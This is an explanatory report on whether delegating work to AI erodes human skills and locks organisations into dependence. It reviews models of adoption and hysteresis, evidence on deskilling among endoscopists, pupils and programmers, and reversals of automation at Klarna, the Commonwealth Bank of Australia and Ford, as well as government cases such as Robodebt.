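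Park and colleagues also estimated the forgetting rate β in education, medicine, navigation and aviation. Each estimate comes from one measured decline, so the model necessarily reproduces that decline. They say that current evidence supports the decay rates but not the threshold or the two stable states.

### Experts adopt above 1, dependent users return below 0.32

A person's own history matters more in Lambiotte (2026), *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*. A person who works without AI earns an amount equal to their skill s, which is 1 for an expert. An AI user earns b, the benefit of AI-assisted work after costs, whatever their own skill. Skill rises at the rate λ(1 − s) without AI and falls at the rate λs with it. From time to time people compare themselves with a random other person, and are more likely to copy someone who earns more. The fraction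 x of people who use AI then changes as

dx/dt = kx(1 − x)(b − m)

where m is the average skill of the people who do not use AI, and k sets the speed of imitation.

In a population of experts, m is 1, so AI spreads only if b is above 1. Returning to unaided work is harder, because someone who gives up AI after long reliance starts with almost no skill and earns very little. Their skill grows as they practise, but every comparison with an AI user may draw them back to AI before they have recovered. The population returns to unaided work if each person who quits converts more than one AI user before resuming AI use. This is the earlier condition for a spread, applied to abandoning AI.

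Lambiotte shows that holdouts can start a return from universal AI use when their skill, averaged over the time they hold out, exceeds the benefit of using AI, b. In the central case, where skills take about five rounds of comparison to adapt, this average is 0.32, so both universal use and no use are stable when b is between 0.32 and 1. In simulations of 10,000 AI users, 20 holdouts could start a return when b was 0.30 but not when it was 0.34.

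The return threshold depends on how fast people relearn. If they relearn twice as fast, the threshold rises to 0.49, so AI has to lose less of its benefit before they go back. The speed of forgetting does not affect the threshold, because the holdouts have already lost their skill. Faster forgetting does lower the tipping share. At a benefit of 0.6, that share is 71 per cent when people forget half as fast as they learn, 59 per cent when the rates are equal and 48 per cent when they forget twice as fast. These figures assume that skills have had time to adjust to the level of AI use.

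### A temporary price cut

Suppose an expert working alone earns €1,000 a week. With AI, the work is worth €1,300, but the supplier charges €700, which leaves the expert €600, so most experts work without AI. The supplier then cuts its charge to €100 to win customers, and experts who use AI keep €1,200. Experts start to switch, and their skills begin to fade. When the old price returns, experts who use AI again keep only €600, but those who have lost most of their skill would earn even less alone, so they keep using it.

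Lambiotte simulates this change by raising the benefit from 0.6 to 1.2 and then returning it to 0.6. People choose at random in 2 per cent of their reviews, so there is always somebody to copy. These random choices also narrow the range of benefits with two stable states to between 0.48 and 0.82. When people reviewed their choice once a week, a 15-week price cut had no lasting effect in any of 20 runs. High use persisted in 30 per cent of runs after a 16-week cut and in all runs after a 17-week cut. When people forgot at a quarter of the central rate, the cut had to last about 37 weeks for high use to persist.

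Much of the lock-in in this model depends on people not looking ahead. With the same learning rate, someone who started again from nothing would earn €600 a week after less than five weeks of practice. They would lose about €1,170 before then and recover it during the twelfth week. A person with modest savings would do this gladly, and so would an employer who expected to keep them. If skills took three years to adapt instead of five weeks, breaking even would take almost seven years, and returning would be a much harder decision. Lambiotte did not calibrate the model to data, so the four months illustrate how a temporary price cut could work and are not a forecast.

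### Why average skill does not predict the outcome

Two populations can start with the same average skill and AI use but end up in opposite states, according to the boundary that Lambiotte estimated in simulations. For example, each might have 10,000 people, of whom 7,000 use AI and 6,000 are experts, while the other 4,000 have no unaided skill. With an AI benefit of 0.6, AI use dies out if all 3,000 people who work without AI are experts, but everybody ends up relying on AI if only 1,200 of them are and the other 4,800 experts use it.

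In this example, skill held by a non-user has about three times as much influence on the outcome as skill held by an AI user, because other people can see its effect on earnings. An expert who works without AI earns visibly more than the AI users, so others imitate them. Among AI users, experts and novices earn the same, so an expert's skill doesn't make unaided work look attractive. These experts still help sustain unaided work a little, because they bring some skill with them if they return to it, but that skill fades while they use AI.

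A profession that measures only average skill can also miss a split among its members. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) simulates populations in which about 40 per cent of people use AI and average skill is about 0.6. When people often switch between working with and without AI, most have middling skill. When they rarely switch, the population divides into experts and people who can do very little without AI.

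### How much skill people have to lose

Frigerio and colleagues include a force that works against the loop. AI-assisted work tends to look alike, so where clients pay for originality it loses value as more people use AI. If expert work is worth 1 and this loss grows evenly with use, two stable states are possible only if

(1 − η)/(1 + ρ) − c > 8m

Here η is the skill that remains after long reliance, so people lose a share 1 − η. The ratio ρ compares how long people keep to one way of working with how long their skills take to adapt. The parameter c is the value that AI-assisted work loses when everybody uses it, and m is the rate at which people switch at random. Without random switching, the left side is also the width of the range of benefits over which both states are stable.

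The ratio ρ matters because people who keep working without AI keep their skill, so the spread of AI does little to make unaided work look worse. When Frigerio and colleagues gave everyone the population's average skill, both states were stable for benefits from 0.33 to 0.92. When each person had their own skill and ρ was about 1, both were stable only from 0.79 to 0.96. Park and colleagues' equations also use one average capability for everyone, so they probably overstate the range too.

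How far skill falls is just as important. Huang and Vishnoi, Park and colleagues, and Lambiotte all let long reliance reduce skill to zero or almost zero, which makes the feedback as strong as possible. With Frigerio and colleagues' settings for crowding and random switching, and a ρ of 1, people would have to lose more than 53 per cent of their skill for two stable states to exist. A loss of a fifth would produce only one. Even without crowding or random switching, and with the ρ of 0.4 from Lambiotte's central case, a loss of a fifth would allow two stable states only for benefits between about 0.86 and 1. In one much-cited study, experienced endoscopists' unaided detection rate fell by about a fifth, although longer reliance might reduce it further.

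Design choices can therefore decide whether the loop creates a second state. A tool that makes users reach their own answer first would leave them with more skill and could keep high delegation from sustaining itself. Making AI's output more varied has the less welcome effect of weakening crowding. In one of Frigerio and colleagues' examples, it lowers from 0.79 to 0.65 the benefit at which people return.

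### AI use as an epidemic

Some models leave out individual skill and treat reliance as something people catch from one another. In the simplest epidemic model, AI users persuade others at a rate b and give up AI at a rate g:

dx/dt = bx(1 − x) − gx

Use dies out if b is at most g, and otherwise settles at 1 − g/b. There is a threshold at b = g, but only one stable state for any given pair of rates, and if b falls, use falls back along the same path. Adding a group of dependent users who take longer to quit raises the final level of use without creating a second stable state.

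*Large-Language Models as a Cognitive Virus* (Solé, Ruffini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes people who do not use language models, people who do, and people who have become persistently dependent on them. Its model produces tipping points and lock-in, but it also includes collective reinforcement, in which wider use strengthens the process beyond ordinary person-to-person spread. Comparing AI use to a virus does not show that this reinforcement exists. Researchers would have to show that when twice as many people around someone use AI, that person is more than twice as likely to become dependent, or much less likely to recover.

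Skill can also collapse in a model where nobody chooses how much to delegate. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) let AI change how reasoning ability and accumulated knowledge support each other. If reasoning contributes too little to knowledge, the stable state with positive levels of both disappears at a fold. Losing that state would be serious, but it would not show that high and low delegation can each sustain themselves. Jolakoski and colleagues say that whether AI causes irreversible decline is an open empirical question.

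### Firms that keep a human fallback

Employers could interrupt the loop, because they often decide how much work their staff do without AI. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm that makes this decision over two periods. In the model, AI outperforms the employee when it works, but it sometimes fails and the employee has to take over. Keeping the employee involved lowers output today but preserves the skill needed for those failures.

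An insurer may have little incentive to keep a claims assessor in practice. As a rough example, suppose AI processes 100 claims a day, an assessor in practice processes 60 and one out of practice processes 30. To stay in practice, the assessor must work without AI one day in five. If AI fails on 5 per cent of days, keeping the assessor in practice means the insurer processes about six fewer claims a day on average. Unless mistakes during a failure are very costly, practice is worthwhile only if AI fails on more than 21 per cent of days. A well-informed insurer may therefore deliberately let the skill decline. Singh and colleagues cite a model by Caosun and Aral in which people who look ahead also choose a level of AI use that makes them lose their skill in the long run.

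Singh and colleagues separate AI's capability, which is how good its work is when it functions, from its reliability, which is how often it functions. Firms need a fallback less often when AI becomes more reliable, but not when it only becomes more capable. Greater reliability does not always reduce training, because in their model employees learn most from a system that usually works but sometimes fails.

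Which employees keep their skill depends on whether they can leave the firm. If employees cannot leave, the firm gives the most practice to the least skilled, because they have the most to learn and improving their skill adds the most to the firm's fallback. If employees are free to leave, practice also helps the firm attract people who want to build their careers, and the firm may concentrate it on those whose skill is already close to the AI's. The least skilled could then lose the practice they need to work without the AI.

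Mobility also lets other firms benefit from the training. When employees care little about what a job teaches them, firms invest less in their practice than they would if staff could not leave. Of two identical firms, one may train its staff while the other hires people who are already trained. Singh and colleagues do not test for two stable levels of delegation, but their model suggests how skill loss among individual workers could link firms' decisions. If fewer firms train, other firms find it harder to hire people who can work without AI, so more of them may stop keeping a fallback.

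### When AI beats the experts

The skilled states in Huang and Vishnoi and in Park and colleagues, and the population of experts in Lambiotte, last only while AI falls short of expert work. Once AI-assisted work is clearly worth more than an expert's, low delegation is no longer stable, and a temporary ban would only delay the shift to high delegation. It remains uncertain whether people could return to doing the work themselves if AI later became expensive, failed or became illegal for that work.

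Different tasks reach this point at different times. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5.2 matched or beat a human professional on 41.3 per cent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Low delegation has probably stopped being stable for any types of project that AI reliably completes for less than a professional charges. Where AI nearly always fails, high delegation may not be stable either, because even a person out of practice would soon do better. Two stable states are most likely for work between these extremes, where AI is useful but a practised expert is still worth more. The overall rate does not show how many types of work fall into each group. It also measures only quality, while b depends on cost as well.

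The best result on the index was 2.5 per cent 13 months earlier, so some types of work may pass through the range with two stable states within months. After that, the return threshold determines whether people go back to working without AI. If AI-assisted work is worth 1.5 times an expert's and people return only when it falls below 0.32 times, as in Lambiotte's central case, it would have to lose nearly four-fifths of its value before they returned.

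## Do skills lost to AI use come back?

In Lambiotte's model, how readily people go back to working without AI depends on how fast they regain lost skills. Suppose people who give up AI start with no skill and regain half of what is missing every month. They average 88 per cent of full skill over their first year of unaided work, so people could start going back once AI-assisted work was worth less than 88 per cent of an expert's unaided work. If regaining half takes a year, they average only 28 per cent, and AI-assisted work would have to be worth less than that.

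Researchers have often measured how much worse people do after using AI, but rarely how fast they recover. They also use the word "deskilling" for three different problems. A trained person can lose a skill, a newcomer can fail to acquire it, and an organisation can lose the people who had it. The European Society for Organ Transplantation, in *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, calls the second problem "never-skilling". The distinction matters for recovery because people usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, but a newcomer has to learn it from scratch, and an organisation without experts has no one who can teach it.

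### From pilots to endoscopists

Lisanne Bainbridge warned in 1983 that automation takes away the practice that keeps operators skilled. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) cites a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues, which found that pilots in automated cockpits had declined in the flying skills they rarely practised, most clearly in cognitive skills such as navigation and recalling procedures. Most of the work that organisations now delegate to AI is also cognitive, so pilots' navigation is probably a better guide to how delegation affects skills than their handling of the controls.

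The best-known evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen. The AI then switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after. The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

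Lack of practice is an unlikely cause. In the second period, the endoscopists did 82 per cent as many examinations without AI as in the first. They had an average of 27.6 years' experience and still did nearly half of their examinations without AI, so it is hard to believe that they forgot a fifth of their skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that relying on AI made them less motivated and less focused when it was off. If so, they lost attention rather than ability, and attention might return soon after a hospital removes the AI.

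The fall may also have nothing to do with AI. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to examine patients from the waiting list. The number of examinations nearly doubled, so the endoscopists may have had less time for each patient. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long the endoscopists spent looking, as Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. On days with AI, the detection rate was 25.3 per cent, lower than the endoscopists had achieved before they had any AI. That difference could be due to chance. If it is real, either their skill fell by more than the AI added, or a change in patients or workload lowered detection rates both with and without AI.

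*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians other than this study. Some later accounts misdescribe the study. The centres kept their AI throughout, and all 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, but the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* reports a loss after AI was withdrawn, especially among less experienced endoscopists.

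### A trial that took AI away

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) measured how often 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. The endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI and after its removal.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
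|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before AI. For the experienced endoscopists, the results are compatible with any change between a fall to about 23 per cent and a rise to about 31 per cent. The same proportional loss as in the Polish study would have taken them to about 22 per cent, just outside that range.

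Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once the AI is gone. Their averages cannot show whether the skill recovered quickly or was never lost. If endoscopists lost a fifth of their detection rate and the loss then halved every month, the average loss over six months would be about 5 per cent. That would lower a rate of 28 per cent by little more than one percentage point, too small a drop to detect in a trial of this size. The results are much harder to reconcile with a large, lasting loss.

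This trial is limited evidence for two reasons. AI did not improve the experienced endoscopists' detection, so they may have largely ignored it and had no reliance to recover from. The less experienced group benefited from AI but was still learning. Their examinations after AI was removed came an average of 17 months later than those before it was introduced, and ordinary progress over that time could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven also did 25 examinations or fewer after the removal.

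A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), followed endoscopists at a Japanese hospital for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms, although the hospital never removed the AI. In 4,712 matched examinations, detection without AI did not decline. Endoscopists who already had high detection rates improved, and those with low rates stayed about the same. If mixing AI and unaided work gradually wore skills away, the loss should have been easier to see after three years than after three months. But the study covered a single hospital, the research team included developers of the AI, and growing experience could again have masked a loss.

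Very few studies therefore follow people after AI is removed. None of those described here tracks the return of a lost skill from week to week, as would be needed to inform the models. A hospital group could do this by switching off AI at its clinics on different, randomly chosen dates and comparing detection rates by the number of weeks since removal. For skills that people do not use every day, the tests would serve as practice, a problem Trattner raises for experiments on fact-checking. Researchers could avoid this by testing a different random group each week.

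### Less skill or less effort?

In short experiments, losses appear too quickly to be forgetting. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some of 1,222 online participants an AI assistant for a series of problems. They then removed it and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone.

| Experiment | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, no AI before | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI before |
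|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions with a pretest | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. They excluded 43 people from the group without AI and 6 from the group with it. When they instead screened everyone with a pretest taken without AI, the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

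People don't forget how to do fractions in 15 minutes. The participants with AI had practiced less on the harder problems, and they may also have been less willing to try, since their pay did not depend on correct answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take. Unaided work then feels harder, which makes AI more tempting next time. This loop could keep people delegating even if they have lost no ability. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they cannot say whether the effect fades overnight or builds up over months of use.

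How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, those who said they mainly asked it for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems alone. Those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who had never had AI. But the participants chose how to use it, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

Other short experiments found no harm. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) compared participants who had used AI with those who had worked without it, on follow-up questions that everyone answered without AI. Less educated participants who had used AI scored 0.17 standard deviations higher, and more educated ones did no worse. The questions were about the problem they had just worked on, so the gain may be better recall of that problem rather than a skill they could use on a new one. Trattner also describes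 an experiment by Karny and colleagues in which AI helped with a dynamic decision-making task while it was available, with neither a loss nor a gain detected afterwards.

### Skills that newcomers never gain

The evidence of harm is stronger for people who are still learning. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school pupils. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, some with an AI tutor that had safeguards to protect learning, and some without AI. Once access ended, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI, a loss that the safeguards largely prevented.

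Trattner distinguishes doing worse than people who practised without AI from doing worse than before. The Turkish pupils may not have lost anything they knew, but they missed learning that the others gained. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) note in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* that the test came within the same 90-minute session, so it cannot show whether the pupils caught up later.

Strömberg and colleagues followed pupils for much longer. They used 30 months of school records for 26,811 pupils in one Chinese county and asked the pupils when they had started using AI. Compared with pupils who never used it, those who started got 18 per cent higher marks for homework and finished it faster, but their monthly exam scores were 20 per cent lower within six months. Scores in the entrance exams for high school and college fell by 24 and 18 per cent, and the full loss took about two years to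 appear.

These effects are suspiciously large. A 20 per cent fall in monthly scores is 1.4 standard deviations, which on a bell curve would move an average pupil below about 92 per cent of the others. Averaging across subjects shrinks the standard deviation, which makes the effect look larger. Strömberg and colleagues say the effect is about half as large by the more usual measure, which is still large. Pupils chose when to start using AI, and some may have started just as they were losing interest in school. The losses were concentrated among the roughly 80 per cent of users who finished homework so quickly that AI had probably done it. Users who spent as long on homework as other pupils lost little.

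The loss from five months of AI use also shrank, from about 25 per cent in early 2023 to about 16 per cent by June 2025. Pupils or teachers may have learned to use AI in less harmful ways. This is adaptation to AI rather than recovery after giving it up, but it matters for the models because people who lose less skill can more easily go back to working without AI.

There is similar evidence from programming. Trattner reports that Shen and Tamkin found in a randomised experiment that developers who had AI while working with an unfamiliar software library mastered it less well than those who did not. A junior developer who delegates such work may therefore never reach the skill level at which experts start in the skill-loss models.

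Some medical trainees have gained from AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reviewed the past records of only six endoscopists and found that those who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures than those who had trained conventionally. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees practised stitching kidney wounds with a surgical robot. Those who had used AI to see an expert's movements still did better than the others in three sessions without guidance.

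The most likely reason for the difference is how much of the work the learner still does. A trainee who sees the path of an expert's needle still has to make the stitch, but a pupil can copy an answer without doing any mathematics. The guarded tutor is the best evidence for this, because Bastani and colleagues assigned it at random. The question is still open for endoscopists. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combines five randomised trials in which AI helped while it was on, and names unaided performance after such training as the priority for research.

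### Self-reports and assisted scores

Self-reports are a poor substitute for tests. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over six months, with 21, 36 and 23 respondents. The share who reported using AI daily rose from 52 to 96 per cent. On the survey's four mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 95 per cent on the easiest to 48 per cent on the hardest.

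That fall is a difference between problems, not a decline over time. Respondents could use ChatGPT, so the scores do not measure unaided skill. The survey had no comparison group or significance tests and sampled different people in each round, so it cannot show whether anyone lost or regained a skill.

Its most useful result is that, on the hardest problem, the share of respondents who thought their answer was right was about 35 percentage points higher than the share who were right. If people overrate what they produce with AI, they will go back to unaided work later than Lambiotte's model predicts, because the model assumes that they can see which way of working works better for them.

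In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants consistently scored higher on logic puzzles with AI than they later did alone. An employer who tracks only assisted output could therefore miss a decline in skill until the AI fails.

### When the experts have gone

None of these studies measures what happens when an organisation loses the people who have a skill. That loss may be the slowest to reverse. Pedersen and colleagues cite an estimate that endoscopists need about 325 colonoscopies to reach adequate detection in male patients and 539 in female patients. At 200 a year, that takes about one and a half to three years, and trainees need an expert to supervise them.

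Suppose a hospital group needs 50 endoscopists who can work without AI. If it still has 50 who are out of practice, and each month they regain half of whatever skill they still lack, they will recover almost completely within six months. If only ten experts remain and each can train one newcomer every two years, the group will have 20 after two years, 40 after four, and all 50 only in the sixth year, even if nobody retires and newcomers start teaching as soon as they are trained.

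A hospital could recover faster by hiring experts from elsewhere, but that would not increase the number of experts in the profession. The loss is slow to reverse only when most employers have stopped training people, and no employer can fix that alone.

A fall in junior hiring would be an early but weak sign of such a loss. Employers also hire fewer juniors in a recession, and they may still train the smaller intake just as well. A firm could also hire as many juniors as before but let AI do the work they used to learn from. A better measure would be how many people in each age group can do the work to a professional standard without AI, and how many trainees they could supervise. If most of them were close to retirement, the profession would have only a few years to start training again, even if it still looked fully skilled.

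## What happens when firms and governments try to reverse delegation?

Attempts to return work from AI to people are the most direct test of hysteresis, in which a change persists after its cause has gone. If an organisation can take work back once its reason for delegating has gone, and pays no more to do so than it paid to delegate, there is little reason to infer a second stable state. An organisation that keeps delegating work it would not start delegating today would be evidence of hysteresis.

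In the best-known recent cases, managers discovered that AI had never been as good as they thought. It had not become worse or more expensive, but the effect is much the same for the test, because the managers lost their reason for delegating.

### Klarna kept its chatbot

Klarna, the Swedish pay-later company, announced in February 2024 that its AI chatbot had handled two-thirds of customer service chats in its first month and could do the work of 700 agents. In May 2025 Klarna began recruiting people again. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much focus on cost had lowered quality, and promised that customers would always be able to reach a human.

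The delegation share (here, the fraction of inquiries that the chatbot handles) had hardly changed, although headlines called the company's move a retreat from AI. It was still two-thirds, according to CX Dive, a customer service trade publication. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company was "very much still AI-first". In *Klarna CEO*, an interview with Kantrowitz (2025), Siemiatkowski said that AI was getting more of the work. SupplyChainBrain (2025) reported that by November AI was doing the work of 853 full-time staff.

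Klarna could probably have returned much more work to people. Siemiatkowski said in a later interview, summarised by CX Dive, that the agents Klarna stopped using had worked for outsourcing companies and moved on to other clients. Klarna now recruits some of its new agents from among its own customers, who choose their own hours, as Uber drivers do. Since agents are this easy to find, the most likely reason Klarna delegates so much is that AI still saves money on simple questions, such as whether a payment has arrived.

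In the same interview, Siemiatkowski compared human service to handmade furniture, which people came to appreciate more once factories made furniture cheap. If he is right, employing people becomes more attractive as rivals automate. Each firm that adopts AI would then lead fewer others to adopt it, making two stable states less likely.

### Forty-five jobs at an Australian bank

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because of a new AI voice bot. In August it reversed the decision and admitted an error, according to the Australian technology publication Information Age.

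The bank had said the bot reduced calls by 2,000 a week, while staff reported rising workloads, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*. The union said calls were increasing and the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. It took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, according to National Technology News' *CommBank reverses plans to replace call centre roles with AI*.

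The bank let the 45 employees keep their jobs, move to other roles or leave, according to HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*. It didn't need to recruit or retrain anyone. The case shows that a quick reversal can be easy, but it happened too early to test hysteresis, which would have had to build up as people left and routines changed. Cancelling the redundancies is also different from withdrawing the bot.

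### Ford's missing engineers

Ford waited longer to reverse course. It had come to rely more and more on automated quality systems, and by mid-2024 its recalls were costing $4.8 billion a year. In June 2026 it said it had brought in 350 veteran engineers over the previous three years. Charles Poon, a vice president, said Ford had mistakenly expected AI and a set of design requirements to produce a high-quality product.

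Stan (2026) explains in *Ford rehired 350 engineers to fix what its AI systems got wrong* that experienced engineers had left before anyone recorded what they knew. Why they left is less clear. Stan calls Poon vague on the matter, while Illingworth (2026) writes in *The Work AI Handed Back* that Ford let them go. The 350 included former employees, supplier staff and people promoted from within, so Ford did not depend on getting the same people back. It could replace them because the industry still had engineers with decades of practice, but even then Ford added only about ten a month.

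Ford also kept using AI. The veteran engineers it hired train younger staff, run compulsory design reviews and reprogram the AI tools, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Ford’s AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire ‘Gray Beard’ Engineers*. An AI vision system with more than 1,000 cameras still inspects parts at 33 plants, as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*. Ford restored the expertise around its AI and changed how it delegated, so we can learn little from this case about whether it could return to inspection by people alone.

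The engineers' contribution is also uncertain. Ford rose from tenth among mainstream brands in JD Power's 2025 survey of new-car quality to first in 2026, and its managers credit the veteran engineers. But by the 2025 survey, the hiring had been under way for about two years. Either the engineers' work took a long time to reach finished cars or something else improved quality.

### What people charge to come back

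Rehiring can cost more than keeping people would have. SHL, which makes employment tests, published a survey in October 2026 that included people whose employer had replaced them with AI and later asked them to return. Of these, 51 per cent wanted a substantial pay rise, 42 per cent wanted written guarantees of job security and 8 per cent would not return, according to SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026).

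Having to pay workers more to return creates hysteresis. Suppose an insurer's 100 claims assessors cost €5 million a year and an AI system costs €3 million. The insurer should keep the assessors if the AI's mistakes would cost more than €2 million. It expects them to cost €1 million and replaces the assessors, but the mistakes cost €2.3 million. If the assessors now want 10 per cent more to return, they would cost €5.5 million, and rehiring them would save money only if the AI's mistakes cost more than €2.5 million. The insurer therefore keeps the AI, though it would not have replaced the assessors had it known what the mistakes would cost.

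But pay could also fall. The research firm Forrester expects employers to quietly reverse half of their AI layoffs by hiring workers offshore or at lower wages (Stan, 2026, *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*). If the insurer could hire assessors for 10 per cent less than before, it would drop the AI once mistakes cost more than €1.5 million. Some of that saving would go on teaching new offshore staff what the old assessors knew.

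Even where returning is expensive, this kind of hysteresis belongs to one firm and, like other switching costs, gives the industry no tipping share.

### Benefit debts and fraud scores

Governments have reversed automation on a larger scale, but the two most famous cases involved much simpler technology than today's AI.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran at full scale from 2016 to 2019, used a fixed rule that spread a welfare recipient's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Anyone with irregular work could appear to have hidden income, and had to prove otherwise. The scheme started up to 20,000 of these reviews a week, compared with about 20,000 a year when officials started them.

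From 2013, the tax authority in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal used a model trained on past cases to choose which claims officials should check. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was Dutch. Officials still made the decisions, and much of the harm came from them and from the law. Officials treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded a whole year's benefit back over small errors.

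Both governments stopped the automation easily once they had decided to. In November 2019 Australia stopped raising debts from averaged income alone, days before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. The Dutch authority could remove nationality from its risk selection without hiring anyone to replace the model.

Repairing the damage was far harder. Australia announced in 2020 that it would refund A$721 million, and the Dutch government was still compensating tens of thousands of parents years after it resigned over the scandal in January 2021. These costs make the decision to automate look terrible in hindsight, but they are not hysteresis. They give a government no reason to keep using the system, because it owes the refunds either way.

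| Case | What people handed over | Time until reversal | What prompted it | Were staff still available? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna | Two-thirds of customer chats, to an AI chatbot | 15 months | Lower quality | Yes, easily hired |
| Commonwealth Bank | Some phone calls, to an AI voice bot | About a month after the job cuts were announced | Rising workloads and a union dispute | Yes, still employed |
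| Ford | Quality checks, to automated and AI systems | Several years | Defects and recalls | In part, many had left |
| Robodebt | Calculation of debts, to a fixed rule | Over three years | Legal challenges | Yes, but for far fewer cases |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Choice of claims to check, to a learned risk model | At least five years | Journalists, parliament and regulators | Yes, officials still decided cases |

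Robodebt also shows how ambiguous a return to the old state can be. Officials could not have taken over a workload 50 times as large as their old one, so most of those reviews stopped. Australia replaced bad automation with better automation, as Ford and Klarna did, rather than going back to paper. Since late 2020, its welfare agency has automatically filled in many recipients' earnings from the payroll data that employers report, which makes averaging largely unnecessary.

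Clear cases of governments withdrawing modern AI from routine work are harder to find. In January 2025 the *Guardian* reported that British ministers had dropped at least six AI prototypes for the welfare system, including one meant to speed up disability payments. In dropping prototypes, the ministers decided not to delegate in the first place, and nobody had yet lost the ability to work without the tools.

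### Contracts, budgets and missing staff

A public agency usually has to run a formal competition before buying a replacement for a large system, and its contract may last for years. If the supplier also runs the system, the agency may no longer employ anyone who can judge how well it works. Paying for AI by use makes it easier to leave a supplier. Natalie Buda Smith, the director of digital strategy at the US Library of Congress, calls AI "more like a utility than a capital investment", as Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*.

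Budget commitments can be a bigger obstacle to reversing delegation than contracts. Australian ministers counted on Robodebt to save about A$1.7 billion over five years, so ending it meant finding the money elsewhere. A firm that drops a disappointing system also loses the savings it hoped for, but unlike a government, it has not promised those savings to parliament.

Staff numbers can persist in the same way. Suppose a ministry lets AI assess 60 per cent of claims, and the finance department funds next year's staff according to the number of claims that people assessed this year. The ministry can then afford to assess only 40 per cent by hand, whatever it thinks of the AI. If it had started with 30 per cent delegated, it would have stayed there too. Like the basic Pólya urn, this kind of budgeting preserves any level of delegation without favouring a particular one, so it produces lock-in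 without two stable states.

Cuts can also come before delegation. At a conference in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because the department no longer had the staff or contract support. He wanted AI agents to do the work and report back, with few privileges and continuous monitoring of the networks. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, told the same conference that he favoured keeping humans in the loop. Rojas's department would find it hard to reverse delegation even if AI performed poorly, but the direct cause would be the lack of money. That obstacle would disappear if Congress restored the budget and enough experienced people were willing to return.

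Reversal is also harder the more an agency has delegated. A State Department official estimates that the department's chatbot saves staff about two hours a week on average. Without it, they would lose about 5 per cent of a 40-hour week, which is unpleasant but manageable. An agency whose AI assesses 80 per cent of benefit claims would need five times as many human assessors on the day it switched the AI off. Unlike a firm, it can't close the service while it recruits them, because the law requires it to keep paying benefits.

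### Courts, elections and rivals

The law can also force a reversal that managers don't want. In 2020 a Dutch court stopped SyRI, a government system that combined personal data to flag possible welfare fraud, because it violated the right to private life. A firm can usually keep an AI system that saves money, but a government also needs legal authority for what it does to citizens.

Courts are slow and unreliable safeguards, though. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that Robodebt's method would need new legislation. From 2017 an Australian tribunal repeatedly found that averaged income could not prove a debt, but its rulings settled only individual cases, and the government neither appealed nor stopped using the method. In the Netherlands, the highest administrative court upheld the harsh repayment rule until 2019.

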